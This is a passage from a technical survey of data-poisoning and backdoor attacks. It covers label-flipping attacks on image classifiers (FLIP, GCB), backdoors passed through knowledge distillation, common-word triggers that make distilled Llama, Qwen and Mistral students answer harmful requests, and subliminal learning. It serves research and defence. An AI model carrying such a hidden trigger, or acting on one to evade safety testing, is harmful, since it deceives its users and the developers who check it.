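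MS-COCO, one of the datasets, has 80 categories and therefore 2⁸⁰ possible combinations. Chen and colleagues keep only short combinations that occur in a suitable share of the images, and the attacker then picks whichever would do the most harm. In one test, they changed the annotations of 280 images, about 0.35% of the training set, and found that the attack weakened as the combination grew longer. Their best success rate was 98.2%. On MS-COCO, mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure for this task, fell only from 90.0 to 89.5 for one type of model.

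If each image has a single label, the attacker has no label combinations to exploit. Jha and colleagues point out that the attack then amounts to relabelling random images of one class. Rong and colleagues found a different natural trigger for this case. They assign random weights to the nine pixel positions in a 3×3 square at the bottom right of the image, compute the weighted sum of the pixel values there, and relabel the 5% of training images with the highest sums. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds a faint pattern to the same corner, which raises the sum.

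On CIFAR-10, a small residual network assigned the attacker's class to 89.9% of the test images that naturally had a high sum, but to only 48.2% of the test images with the attacker's pattern added. For a small vision transformer, the figures were 62.7% and 39.1%. Rong and colleagues expect that heavier data augmentation (random changes to images during training) would disrupt the attack.

In both attacks, the trigger has to suit the images. FLIP, by Jha and colleagues, starts from a trigger the attacker chooses and searches for labels that will install it.

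### The problem the attacker would like to solve

Suppose the attacker wants trucks with a certain trigger to come out as deer. Let θ(y) be the parameters that result from training on the labels y. The ideal labels solve

maximise over y: ASR(θ(y)) + λ · CA(θ(y))

subject to θ(y) = argmin_θ L(f(x; θ), y)

ASR is the attack success rate, CA the clean accuracy, x the unaltered training images, f the classifier and L the training loss. The weight λ is the number of points of attack success the attacker would give up for one point of clean accuracy.

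Xiao and colleagues gave the problem the same nested form for support vector machines in 2012, but it is far harder to solve for a deep network. Changing 1,000 of 50,000 labels, each to any of nine wrong classes, allows more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and testing each one takes a full training run. With soft labels, the attacker can use gradient descent instead of searching through these combinations. The attacker then needs to know how the final parameters respond to each label. Calculating this exactly requires differentiating through the whole of training, which takes about 39,000 steps for the trainer's models in these experiments.

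Jha and colleagues first tried to replace the network with a neural tangent kernel, a simpler model that approximates how a very wide network trains. The computing resources this required grew with the square of the number of classes, and they could use it only for two-class problems.

### How FLIP finds the labels

FLIP avoids the inner problem by having the attacker train a backdoored model in the ordinary way, then look for labels that make training on clean images follow the same path. This technique, called trajectory matching, comes from dataset distillation, where researchers use it to build a small synthetic training set that has nearly the same effect as a large real one.

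The attacker first copies all 5,000 truck images in CIFAR-10, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them deer and combines them with the 50,000 clean examples. A model trained on this set acquires the backdoor as usual. Jha and colleagues call this model an expert. The attacker can't give it to the trainer, who will train a new model, but can record how its parameters change during training. The main experiments use 50 experts with different random starting points and batch orders. Each trains for 20 epochs (passes through the data), and the attacker saves its parameters about four times per epoch.

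The next stage optimises a soft label for every clean image. The attacker picks a saved set of parameters θ_k at random and takes two separate training steps from it. One uses the expert's own batch, including its triggered trucks labelled deer, and leads to θ_{k+1}. The other uses the same batch with the trigger removed from every image and the current soft labels in place of the expert's labels, and leads to φ_{k+1}. The loss measures how far apart the two steps end:

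L_param = ‖θ_{k+1} − φ_{k+1}‖² / ‖θ_{k+1} − θ_k‖²

Without the denominator, updates from early in training would dominate the loss, because their gradients are much larger. Both steps start from the same point and use the same learning rate, which therefore cancels. If g is the expert's gradient and u is the gradient from the soft labels, the loss becomes

L_param = ‖g − u‖² / ‖g‖²

The loss is 0 if the two gradients agree and 1 if u is zero. If the difference between them is a fifth as long as g, the loss is 0.04. Since u is linear in the labels, the loss is a quadratic function of them, and the attacker has to differentiate through only one training step.

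The attacker keeps the labels valid by applying a softmax to adjustable scores, so gradients again vanish near hard labels. Jha and colleagues initialise the scores as the clean hard labels multiplied by a constant. A large constant makes the two steps nearly equal initially, apart from the effect of the triggered images, but leaves almost no gradient for changing the labels. They choose an intermediate value and run the optimisation for 25 passes through the data.

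An annotator can submit only hard labels, so the last stage rounds the result. Each image gets a margin, which is the largest adjustable score of any wrong class minus that of the correct class. For example, a truck image with final scores of 2.0 for truck, 3.5 for deer and 0.5 for cat has a margin of 1.5, while another with 4.0 for truck and 1.0 for deer has a margin of −3.0. The attacker sorts all 50,000 images from largest to smallest margin, takes as many from the top as the label budget allows, and changes each one's label to its highest-scoring wrong class. Choosing images at random or from the bottom of the ranking gives a much weaker attack.

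This rule doesn't require the flips to fall on trucks or to change labels to deer. But in a set of 1,500 flips that Dey and Islam counted, 1,297 fell on trucks, about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set, and 1,209 of the new labels were deer.

The attack takes little compute. With one expert instead of 50, training the expert takes about 10 minutes on a single graphics processor, and optimising the labels takes about 40 minutes.

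### Results on CIFAR-10

Jha and colleagues tested three triggers. The sinusoidal trigger adds faint waves of light and dark bands across the whole image, the patch trigger puts a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in each of the four corners, and the pixel trigger recolours three pixels. They trained ten new models for each setting and measured how many test trucks with the trigger the models classified as deer. The table's clean accuracies are for the FLIP attack with the sinusoidal trigger. The last column shows results for a baseline that relabels randomly chosen trucks as deer, tested with the same trigger.

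| Labels changed | Clean accuracy | Sinusoidal | Four-corner patch | Three pixels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | |
| 150 | 92.26% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% | |
| 300 | 92.09% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% | |
| 500 | 91.73% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.68% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.87% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |

With 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, the sinusoidal trigger worked 99.4% of the time and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The patch trigger worked more than 95% of the time with only 300 flips.

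Random flips reached 94.9% success only at 5,000 flips, where clean accuracy was 82.97%, almost ten points below that of a clean model. The baseline draws its images from the 5,000 trucks in the training set, so every truck is then labelled deer and the model loses the truck class. This accounts for the drop in accuracy, since trucks make up a tenth of the test set. It also means that the 94.9% hardly depends on the trigger, so random relabelling on this scale isn't really a backdoor.

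Jha and colleagues also tried a less naive baseline, which relabels the images that have the highest inner product with the trigger, a measure of how closely their pixels line up with the pattern. At 1,500 flips it reached 32.0%, somewhat better than random flipping. At 5,000 the two gave almost exactly the same result, as they should if both relabel every truck. FLIP's effectiveness evidently does not come from choosing images that resemble the trigger.

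The attack is weaker with the pixel trigger. At 1,500 flips, it succeeded 29.9% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 88.92%. The attack is also weaker on some networks and datasets. With 1,500 flips and the sinusoidal trigger, it succeeded 82.4% of the time on ResNet-18, a larer residual network than the ResNet-32 used in the main experiments, and 69.5% on VGG-19, an older and much larger network. The success rate was about 95% on CIFAR-100 and 57.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

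Most of the small loss in average accuracy comes from one class. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, reran FLIP on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy for each class. Average accuracy fell by 1.7 points, but accuracy on the source class fell by 13.3. Because the source class is one of ten, its loss accounts for 1.33 of the 1.7 points. A trainer with a few hundred reliably labelled test images per class could notice such a drop if they knew what accuracy to expect.

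### What the attacker has to know

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the trainer's images, architecture and optimiser, but not the random initialisation or the batch order. Jha and colleagues then removed this knowledge piece by piece. All figures below are for 1,500 flips on CIFAR-10 with the sinusoidal trigger.

| Change to the main experiment | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No change | 99.8% |
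| One expert instead of 50 | 99.5% |
| Experts train for one epoch instead of 20 | 86.8% |
| Experts have random, untrained parameters | 22.4% |
| Attacker sees 80% of the images | 98.5% |
| Attacker sees 60% of the images | 92.4% |
| Attacker sees 40% of the images | 74.1% |
| Attacker sees 20% of the images | 21.8% |
| Trainer uses a different optimiser | 99.0% |
| Trainer uses ResNet-18 | 98.0% |
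| Trainer uses VGG-19 | 63.0% |
| Trainer fine-tunes a vision transformer | 40.2% |

The two lowest results, one with untrained experts and one with 20% of the images, are no better than the 23.0% achieved by randomly relabelling trucks with the same number of flips, so the optimisation contributes nothing in these cases. Training the experts for one epoch is enough to recover most of the effect.

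Access to the images matters more to the attacker than knowledge of the optimiser. Part of the reason may be that a random fifth of CIFAR-10 contains only about 1,000 trucks, fewer than the 1,297 that FLIP relabelled when it could choose from the whole set. This is good news for a trainer who splits the labelling among many independent workers. It is less reassuring where one company labels everything or where colluding accounts can pool the images they see.

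The VGG-19 result is weak evidence about mismatched architectures, because FLIP reached only 69.5% there even with VGG-19 experts. The vision transformer is a harsher test. It was pretrained on ImageNet, and the trainer updated only its final layer. Labels from experts with half a million parameters still produced the backdoor 40.2% of the time in this model, which has 86 million.

Xu and colleagues found much worse transfer. When FLIP changed 3% of the labels to make a model classify triggered images from every other class as the target, it succeeded only 3.4% of the time on a vision transformer. Their labels came from experts of one residual design, and the attack worked well only on models of a similar design. Allowing any source class doesn't by itself explain this, since Jha and colleagues reached 95.6% under that condition when the architectures matched. The experiments also differ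 in other training details, so it's still unclear how well FLIP transfers in general. Two residual networks seem to be similar enough for the attack to transfer, but using a different family of model may give the trainer real protection.

### How clean images can imitate a triggered one

To see what the optimisation was doing, Jha and colleagues compared three gradients: g from the expert, u from clean images with the optimised labels, and c from clean images with their original labels. At first, u pointed in nearly the same direction as c. After about 200 batches, a little less than one pass through the data, u turned abruptly towards g, and the matching loss fell at the same time.

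The optimiser can combine small shifts from all the images in the batch until their sum approximates the difference between g and c, so no single truck photograph has to produce the gradient of a triggered truck. A batch of 256 images allows at most 2,304 independent directions in a network of about 500,000 parameters. An exact match is therefore generally impossible, but an approximate one seems to be enough.

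It also helps to explain why the inner-product baseline does so poorly. The baseline scores each image separately, using its pixels, whereas FLIP scores images by their contribution to a batch and their effect on the parameters. The two methods rank different images highest. In a two-dimensional projection of the network's internal features, the relabelled images began to merge with those of the target class.

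The analysis gives a better account of how FLIP finds its soft labels than of why the finished attack works. The trainer receives hard labels, at least 97% of them unflipped, and trains for ten times as many epochs as the experts did. By then the model has moved away from any path that the attacker recorded. Jha and colleagues suggest that certain images have an intrinsic relationship with the trigger that depends only weakly on the model. The attack transfers between residual networks and between optimisers, and it succeeds with experts that train for a single epoch, which both support this suggestion. It is still unclear what the relationship consists of, which makes it hard to predict which triggers will work.

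### The 2026 reproduction

In October 2026, Dey and Islam repeated the main CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-32 and 1,500 flips. Over three training runs, the sinusoidal trigger succeeded 99.73% of the time and clean accuracy was 89.47%, compared with the published 99.8% and 89.87%. They used the truck-to-deer labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so this result confirms the effect of those labels on a newly trained model.

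For three other pairs of classes, they generated the labels themselves with the same procedure. The attack's success rate was 99.4% for turning cars into trucks, 94.7% for dogs into cats and 94.4% for cats into dogs. These results are stronger evidence that the method works when others run it. The flips were also more concentrated than before. For dogs into cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 flips were on images of dogs, and 1,499 changed the label to cat.

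Dey and Islam report that the patch trigger did not reproduce. Its success rate was 32.4% in a single run, compared with the published 99.9%. Clean accuracy matched the published figure almost exactly, which suggests that the training itself was sound. They add that the comparison isn't like for like, because they put the patch in one corner instead of four.

Jha and colleagues had put the patch in all four corners so that it would survive random cropping, which cuts off the edges of training images and often removes a patch in one corner. A single patch also covers very little of the image, changing nine of the 1,024 pixels by up to 199 brightness levels out of 255, whereas the sinusoidal trigger changes 951 pixels by at most 6 levels. Together with the failure of the three-pixel trigger, this suggests that FLIP works best with patterns spread over much of the image, although four small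 patches were enough in the original experiments.

### Optimising the trigger as well

An attacker who doesn't care what the trigger looks like can plant a backdoor with far fewer label flips than FLIP needs. Xu and colleagues (2025) returned to triggers that occur naturally in the training images, but their attack, GCB, learns the trigger instead of using one picked by hand.

GCB trains three networks together. A generator takes an image, its class and an on/off switch, and produces an edited image. A recogniser predicts from the edited image whether the switch was on, which pushes the generator to make the two settings easy to distinguish. A discriminator classifies images as real or edited, which pushes the generator to use only variation already present in the dataset. Because all three networks receive the class as an input, the edits tend to change features other than those that define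 the class. On most datasets the generator learned to shift colours, and on handwritten digits it changed features such as stroke thickness.

The attacker then runs the recogniser on the real training images and relabels those that look most like the generator's output with the switch on. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker passes an image through the generator with the switch on.

Xu and colleagues give a short bound that explains why this works. Let δ be the share of images of the relabelled kind that the trained model fails to put in the target class. Let ε be the total variation distance between triggered images and images of the relabelled kind, which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. Then

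ASR ≥ 1 − δ − ε

If δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 93% of the time. δ is small when the relabelled images are easy to tell from the rest, and ε is small when the generator produces realistic images of the relabelled kind. The bound doesn't explain FLIP's success in the same way, because photographs don't normally contain a sinusoidal pattern, so ε would be close to 1 and the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

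On CIFAR-10, changing 0.5% of the labels outside the target class, or about 225, gave 97.9% attack success in the main result and 100% in a separate experiment. Changing 0.1%, or about 45 labels, gave 98.5%. The same rate gave only 45.9% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, with no large drop in any single class. Attack success stayed above 90% on four architectures, including the vision transformer on which FLIP had failed.

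GCB also requires access to less of the training data than FLIP, which needs most of it. With access to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, GCB succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% for FLIP. A single annotator with a modest share of the work could therefore carry out GCB.

Xu and colleagues also compared GCB with the attack of Chen and colleagues on multi-label photographs. GCB succeeded less often (67.5% of the time on one dataset, compared with 87.5% for the older attack), but it left average precision for the source class at 93.5, while the older attack reduced it to 74.8.

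GCB is harder to use than FLIP once the model is trained, because its trigger is different for every image. The attacker has to run each image through the generator and supply the image's true class, whereas FLIP's triggers are fixed patterns that anyone can add to any image. Xu and colleagues did not test what happens if the attacker has to guess the class. Both attacks require someone to alter the image before it reaches the model, which is easy for a file uploaded to a website and harder for a scene in front of a car's camera.

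## Soft labels from an untrusted teacher model

FLIP and GCB change a small share of hard labels, while someone who supplies a teacher model controls every label. Researchers still long regarded distillation as a way to remove backdoors, because the student is trained only on clean images, and a backdoored teacher produces much the same labels for those as a teacher without a backdoor.

Jha and colleagues tested this belief on CIFAR-10. They backdoored a teacher by the conventional method, then distilled it into a student on clean images. The trigger worked 99.9% of the time on the teacher and 0.2% of the time on the student. The student was also slightly more accurate than the teacher on clean images (94.39% against 93.91%). But this backdoor wasn't designed to transfer to a student, and attackers who plan for distillation do much better.

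### softFLIP

softFLIP keeps FLIP's optimised soft labels for all images instead of rounding them to a few hard flips. It mixes each optimised label s with the true hard label y:

ỹ = αy + (1 − α)s

The student trains on a mix of the true label, with weight α, and the optimised label, with weight 1 − α. Suppose the classes are truck, deer and cat, and the optimised label for a truck is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). With α = 0.6, the mixed label is (0.72, 0.24, 0.04). Mixing reduces the L1 distance from the true label from 1.4 to 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56. In general, this distance is at most 2(1 − α), and the true class has a probability of at least α. If α is above 0.5, the true class therefore has the highest probability on every image.

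With unmixed labels and the sinusoidal trigger, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on ResNet-18, with a clean accuracy of 92.97%. When Jha and colleagues first rounded each optimised label to its leading class, the attack succeeded 95.2% of the time and clean accuracy was 92.59%. FLIP had reached 82.4% on the same network with 1,500 flips, so most of the improvement remains after rounding. On ResNet-32, the sinusoidal trigger succeeded every time with both soft and rounded labels. The three-pixel trigger remained weak on that network, succeeding 44.5% of the time with soft labels and 42.1% with rounded ones.

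Rounding discards small changes. An optimised label of (0.8, 0.2, 0) becomes an ordinary truck label, and whatever the 0.2 contributed to the attack is lost. This loss matters more when the attacker also mixes in the true labels, so soft labels mainly help an attacker who has to stay close to the true ones. At α = 0.4, softFLIP succeeded 96.0% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 89.7% when the optimised labels were rounded before mixing. At α = 0.8, softFLIP still succeeded 86.1% of the time.

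softFLIP assigns a label to each image directly, whereas a downloaded teacher has to compute its labels with its own weights. It has to produce suitable labels even for images the attacker has never seen, while classifying well enough that someone wants to use it. softFLIP's results don't show that such a teacher exists.

### Teachers designed to pass on a backdoor

In 2021, Ge and colleagues tried to build a backdoor that passes from teacher to student, using the anti-distillation backdoor attack (ADBA). The attacker controls the teacher's training and trains a simulated student alongside it, adjusting the teacher and the trigger so that the backdoor appears in both. The real student then trains on clean images. Ge and colleagues assumed that the attacker also had these images.

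An ADBA teacher responds to the trigger, so testing the teacher could expose the attack. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called SCAR, in which the teacher classifies triggered images correctly and only the student gets them wrong. The attacker again controls the teacher's training, but doesn't know the student's architecture or the distillation method. Like FLIP, SCAR nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to distil a simulated student, and the outer one is to change the teacher so that this student responds to the trigger while the teacher does not.

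The students trained on clean images with a loss that combined the correct hard labels and the teacher's outputs. The table shows the share of triggered images that each model assigned to the attacker's class in the experiments that used ordinary distillation from a ResNet-50 teacher.

| Experiment | Teacher | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full attack | 1.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 86.3% |
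| CIFAR-10, no simulated student | 2.6% | 82.9% | 51.6% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, plain white patch as trigger | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 50 ImageNet classes, full attack | 2.1% | 81.7% | 72.9% | 53.6% |

The attack lowered the teacher's clean accuracy from 94.12% to 92.47% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.08% to 64.28% on ImageNet. Two standard detection methods failed to find the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 teachers. Chen and colleagues therefore advise developers to test every distilled student, even when the teacher has passed a check.

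The white-patch row raises a doubt about whether the teacher's labels teach the student anything harmful. SCAR normally searches for a trigger that already fools an honest teacher and an honest student, and it fails completely without one. The student may therefore respond to the trigger because most models trained on these images would.

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) tested this explanation by applying the triggers to honest models. They compared their own reimplementation of ADBA with their BackWeak attack, whose trigger has almost no effect on an honest model. In the CIFAR-10 results below, the honest students learned from a teacher without a backdoor.

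| Student | ADBA trigger, honest student | ADBA trigger, attacked student | BackWeak trigger, honest student | BackWeak trigger, attacked student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 95.6% | 91.6% | 3.7% | 97.5% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 95.3% | 94.3% | 3.4% | 93.1% |
| DenseNet | 96.4% | 95.6% | 3.6% | 99.2% |

The ADBA trigger worked slightly better on unattacked students than on attacked ones, so distillation from the malicious teacher added nothing. But on 50 ImageNet classes, the trigger worked only about 1% of the time on unattacked students and 54% to 62% of the time on attacked ones. The attack partly transferred in that case, but it also cut the students' clean accuracy from about 76% to between 52% and 54%, which a trainer would notice.

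Wang and Zhao also tested a simplified SCAR without the simulated student. It succeeded on more than half of the triggered images only when they allowed a strong trigger, one that raised an honest teacher's rate of choosing the attacker's class by 88 percentage points. With BackWeak's trigger, it succeeded about 2% of the time. They conclude that SCAR trains the teacher to resist a pattern that fools other models, and that the student doesn't inherit this resistance. This probably explains a large part of SCAR's success, but it can't explain all of it, because adding the simulated student raised success from 31.4% to 86.3% on EfficientViT in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

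BackWeak is better evidence that a teacher's labels can carry a backdoor. The attacker controls only the teacher and trains it on one half of the dataset. The student trains on clean images from the other half, and its loss weights the correct labels and the teacher's outputs equally. On CIFAR-10, the attacked students' clean accuracy was within 0.7 points of the honest students'. On 50 ImageNet classes, the trigger succeeded 70% to 81% of the time. Even a plain 5×5 white patch, which barely affects honest models, succeeded 75% to 91% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the distillation method.

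Wang and Zhao implant the backdoor by slowly fine-tuning an honest teacher. When they fine-tuned it faster, the teacher responded to the trigger every time, but a student trained by ordinary distillation responded only 3.64% of the time. They suspect that fast training keeps the response to the trigger separate from the features the teacher uses for ordinary images, so its labels for clean images carry no information about the backdoor. Slow training would mix the two. If they are right, this also explains the student with 0.2% success in Jha and colleagues' experiment, and it means that a teacher's own response to a trigger is a poor predictor of what its students will learn.

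### Triggers made of common words

A similar pattern appears in language models. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero et al., 2025) started with six Llama 2 models with published backdoors. When the prompt contained the trigger, these teachers answered between 10% and 93% of harmful requests that they should have refused. The paper then distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 model by training it to match the teacher's probabilities for each token on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. With the trigger present, no student answered more than 6% of the harmful requests.

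The triggers in those models are rare words or phrases, found in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the student saw almost nothing related to them. De Muri and colleagues built a new trigger from several tokens that are each common in the training data but seldom occur together. The complete trigger produces the hidden behaviour in the teacher. A single token from it leaves the teacher's answer looking normal but slightly raises the probabilities of the tokens that would begin the hidden behaviour. The student trains on those probabilities thousands of times. In the researchers' experiments, the student's backdoor became stronger as a larger share of instructions contained at least one of the tokens.

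De Muri and colleagues studied an attacker who fine-tunes the teacher. The trainer controls the distillation and chooses a public dataset for it, which the attacker tries to guess. The researchers measured two hidden behaviours in the students: answering harmful requests and replying in French.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without | French with trigger | French without |
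|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French results show a backdoor in all three students, but the harmful-answer results are less clear. The Mistral student gave harmful answers equally often with and without the trigger, so it had no backdoor for that behaviour. The Qwen student had largely stopped refusing harmful requests even without the trigger, which is dangerous but much easier to find in an ordinary safety test than a backdoor.

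The attack also works better when the attacker anticipates which dataset will be used for distillation. In one experiment with Llama 3 models, a trigger chosen for Alpaca produced harmful answers 23.9% of the time in a student distilled on Alpaca, but only 7.8% and 8.9% of the time in students distilled on two other datasets. The rate for students of an honest teacher was about 10%. When the attacker planned for all three datasets, the rates were 16.9%, 59.9% and 36.9%. A trainer who distils on private or unusual prompts is therefore harder to attack, although some triggers transferred to datasets the attacker had not anticipated.

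### A clean teacher and altered inputs

All of these attacks work through the teacher. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation*, studied the reverse case, where the teacher is uncompromised and the attacker adds images to the distillation set. Adding triggered images with false labels fails if the student relies on the teacher, because the trigger doesn't change the teacher's correct predictions. On CIFAR-100, the success rate of this attack fell from over 80% when the student used only the supplied labels to almost zero when it used only the teacher's outputs.

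Wu and colleagues therefore altered each added image until the honest teacher misclassified it as the attacker's class with the trigger in place, so the teacher itself supplied the false soft label. At test time the attacker needed only the trigger, without the other alterations. On CIFAR-10, several methods of altering the images gave a success rate of 99% or more, even when the student trained on the teacher's outputs alone, but one well-known method reached only 6%.

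This attacker has to change the inputs, so a trainer can prevent the attack by collecting the images and keeping others from adding to them. That does not stop BackWeak, which uses only clean images. A trustworthy teacher rules out BackWeak but does not protect against altered images.

### Subliminal learning

The clean inputs in these experiments are ordinary examples of the task, but a teacher can also influence a student through data with no apparent connection to what the student learns. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one of their experiments, a language model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

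Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. It requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. The version for soft labels and cross-entropy follows from the gradient derived earlier. Suppose the teacher has moved from the shared starting point by a small step u, which reduced some loss of its own. For any input, let J again be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, and let p be the student's prediction. The teacher's logits now differ from the student's by approximately d = Ju, and its probabilities differ by approximately

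y − p ≈ (diag(p) − ppᵀ)d

Here diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The student's training step v is proportional to Jᵀ(y − p). Its inner product with the teacher's step is therefore proportional to

⟨u, Jᵀ(y − p)⟩ ≈ dᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)d = Σ_k p_k d_k² − (Σ_k p_k d_k)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the numbers d_k when class k has probability p_k. A variance is never negative, so to this order of approximation the student's step can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the input. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's step changed the logits of all classes equally, which leaves the soft label unchanged. In every other case, a small enough step by the student also reduces the teacher's training loss, even though the student is trained without that loss or its data.

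If the student starts from different parameters, it has its own matrix of derivatives and its own prediction, so the inner product is no longer a variance and can have either sign. In the owl experiment, the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But developers often fine-tune the teacher and the student from the same base model or initialise the student from the teacher, so a shared start is common.

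### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also devised a small experiment with handwritten digits that makes the effect easier to see. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random parameters as the teacher and learns to match only the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, so it never trains on digit images or labels.

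The student then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.28%, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. All 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so the teacher's training on digits also changed its auxiliary outputs. To match those, the student had to change its own hidden layers, and some of the changes helped it recognise digits.

The theorem covers one step, but this training takes many, and the student soon leaves the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured whether each later step still helped with digits. The cosine similarity between the gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs and the gradient for classifying digits averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the part of each update that helped with digits, the student's accuracy fell to 10.14%, though it matched the auxiliary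 outputs as well as before. The whole effect had therefore come from small pushes in a consistent direction, as can happen in gradient redirection.

Removing that part of the update requires knowing what the teacher might be passing on, so a trainer who suspects an unknown backdoor can't compute the necessary gradient. Kitkana and Arora also tried a more general remedy, which keeps the student close to its starting behaviour early in training and then gradually relaxes the constraint. With this remedy, accuracy on digits fell only to 48.97%.

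### Evidence from language models

In *Beyond Owls* (October 2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested whether subliminal learning can transfer a backdoor. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and had it generate 90,000 number sequences. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. No name or French word appeared in the data, yet the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The rate was 20.2% for female names that had not appeared in the teacher's training.

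In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues found that a student could partly learn a task from soft labels but not from hard ones. They trained the teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task the student could not have seen before. The teacher then produced word lists and answers to general instructions, from which the researchers removed digits and words related to the task. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear fit to the original data. The predictions of a student trained only on the teacher's chosen tokens explained none of it. Hard labels can be enough for other skills. Training on a teacher's chosen tokens in unrelated answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

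The effect in language models is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights fixed. In its experiments, animal preferences transferred best with matrices of intermediate rank and did not transfer when all the weights were trained. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% when it was empty. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

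Dubiński and colleagues trained all their students with LoRA, so their results may depend on it too. But transfer doesn't always require LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer with all weights trained, using teachers whose internal activations the researchers had shifted in a chosen direction. The digit experiment doesn't use LoRA either. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that students in the language-model experiments mostly learn one such shift, but finds that this doesn't explain the digit result. It doesn't fully explain the random-network result either. A single optimised shift matched the student on familiar inputs, but on inputs outside the training range it explained only 11% of the variance, while the student explained 29%. Researchers can produce the effect in several settings but can't yet predict when it will occur.

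The harm need not be visible in either the input or the label. A noise image and three probabilities that stand for nothing are harmless by themselves. Their effect depends on how they move a particular student's parameters, which a reviewer can't see by reading the data. Starting the student from unrelated parameters removes the condition the theorem relies on, but it doesn't stop the other attacks on distillation, since BackWeak passed from a ResNet to a MobileNet and the French trigger passed from Llama 2 to Mistral.

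## Soft labels pooled from many clients

A single hostile teacher can write every label that its student trains on. In federated distillation, the labels are pooled from many clients, so each client controls only part of them. For example, several hospitals may want to learn from one another's patient data without sharing it. Each hospital trains a model on its own data and uses it to produce soft labels for the same set of public examples. A server averages these labels, and each hospital trains its model on the average. The clients exchange neither private data nor parameters, so their models can have different architectures and the messages stay small. However, the server can't see how a client produced its labels, so a hostile client can send any labels it chooses.

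Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, describe an early version. Each client first trains its model on the labelled public data and then on its own private data. A round of collaboration has five steps:

1. Each client computes its class scores for 5,000 randomly chosen public examples and sends them to the server.
2. The server averages the scores for each example.
3. Each client downloads the averages.
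4. Each client trains its model to match the averages on the public examples.
5. Each client trains for a few more epochs on its private data.

Li and Wang tested this with ten clients, each using a different convolutional network. Accuracy rose by an average of 20% over what the clients could reach alone, to only a few percent below what they would have reached by pooling all their data. In other versions, the server trains its own model on the averaged labels and sends that model to the clients.

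### Averaging probabilities or logits

FedMD averages raw logits. Li and Wang don't expect it to make much difference if clients send softmax probabilities instead. That may be true if every client is honest, but a hostile client can send arbitrarily large logits and so shift the average by any amount. Sending probabilities would limit the shift, because each one must lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose N clients label an image, b of them are hostile, and the server averages their probabilities. Each hostile client, like one annotator among N, can move the averaged label by an L1 distance of at most 2/N. Together they can move it by at most

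2b/N

For one hostile client in ten, the limit is 0.2.

If ten clients all honestly report the logits (2, 1, 0), the average of their probabilities is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). If one of them instead puts all its probability on the third class, the average becomes (0.599, 0.220, 0.181). The label changes by a total of 0.18 across the three classes, and the first class still leads easily. In general, if a share α of the clients is hostile and they all put their full probability on the same class, that class can come out on top only if it trails the top class in the honest clients' average by less than α/(1 − α). This limit is 0.11 when one client in ten is hostile and 0.82 when nine in twenty are.

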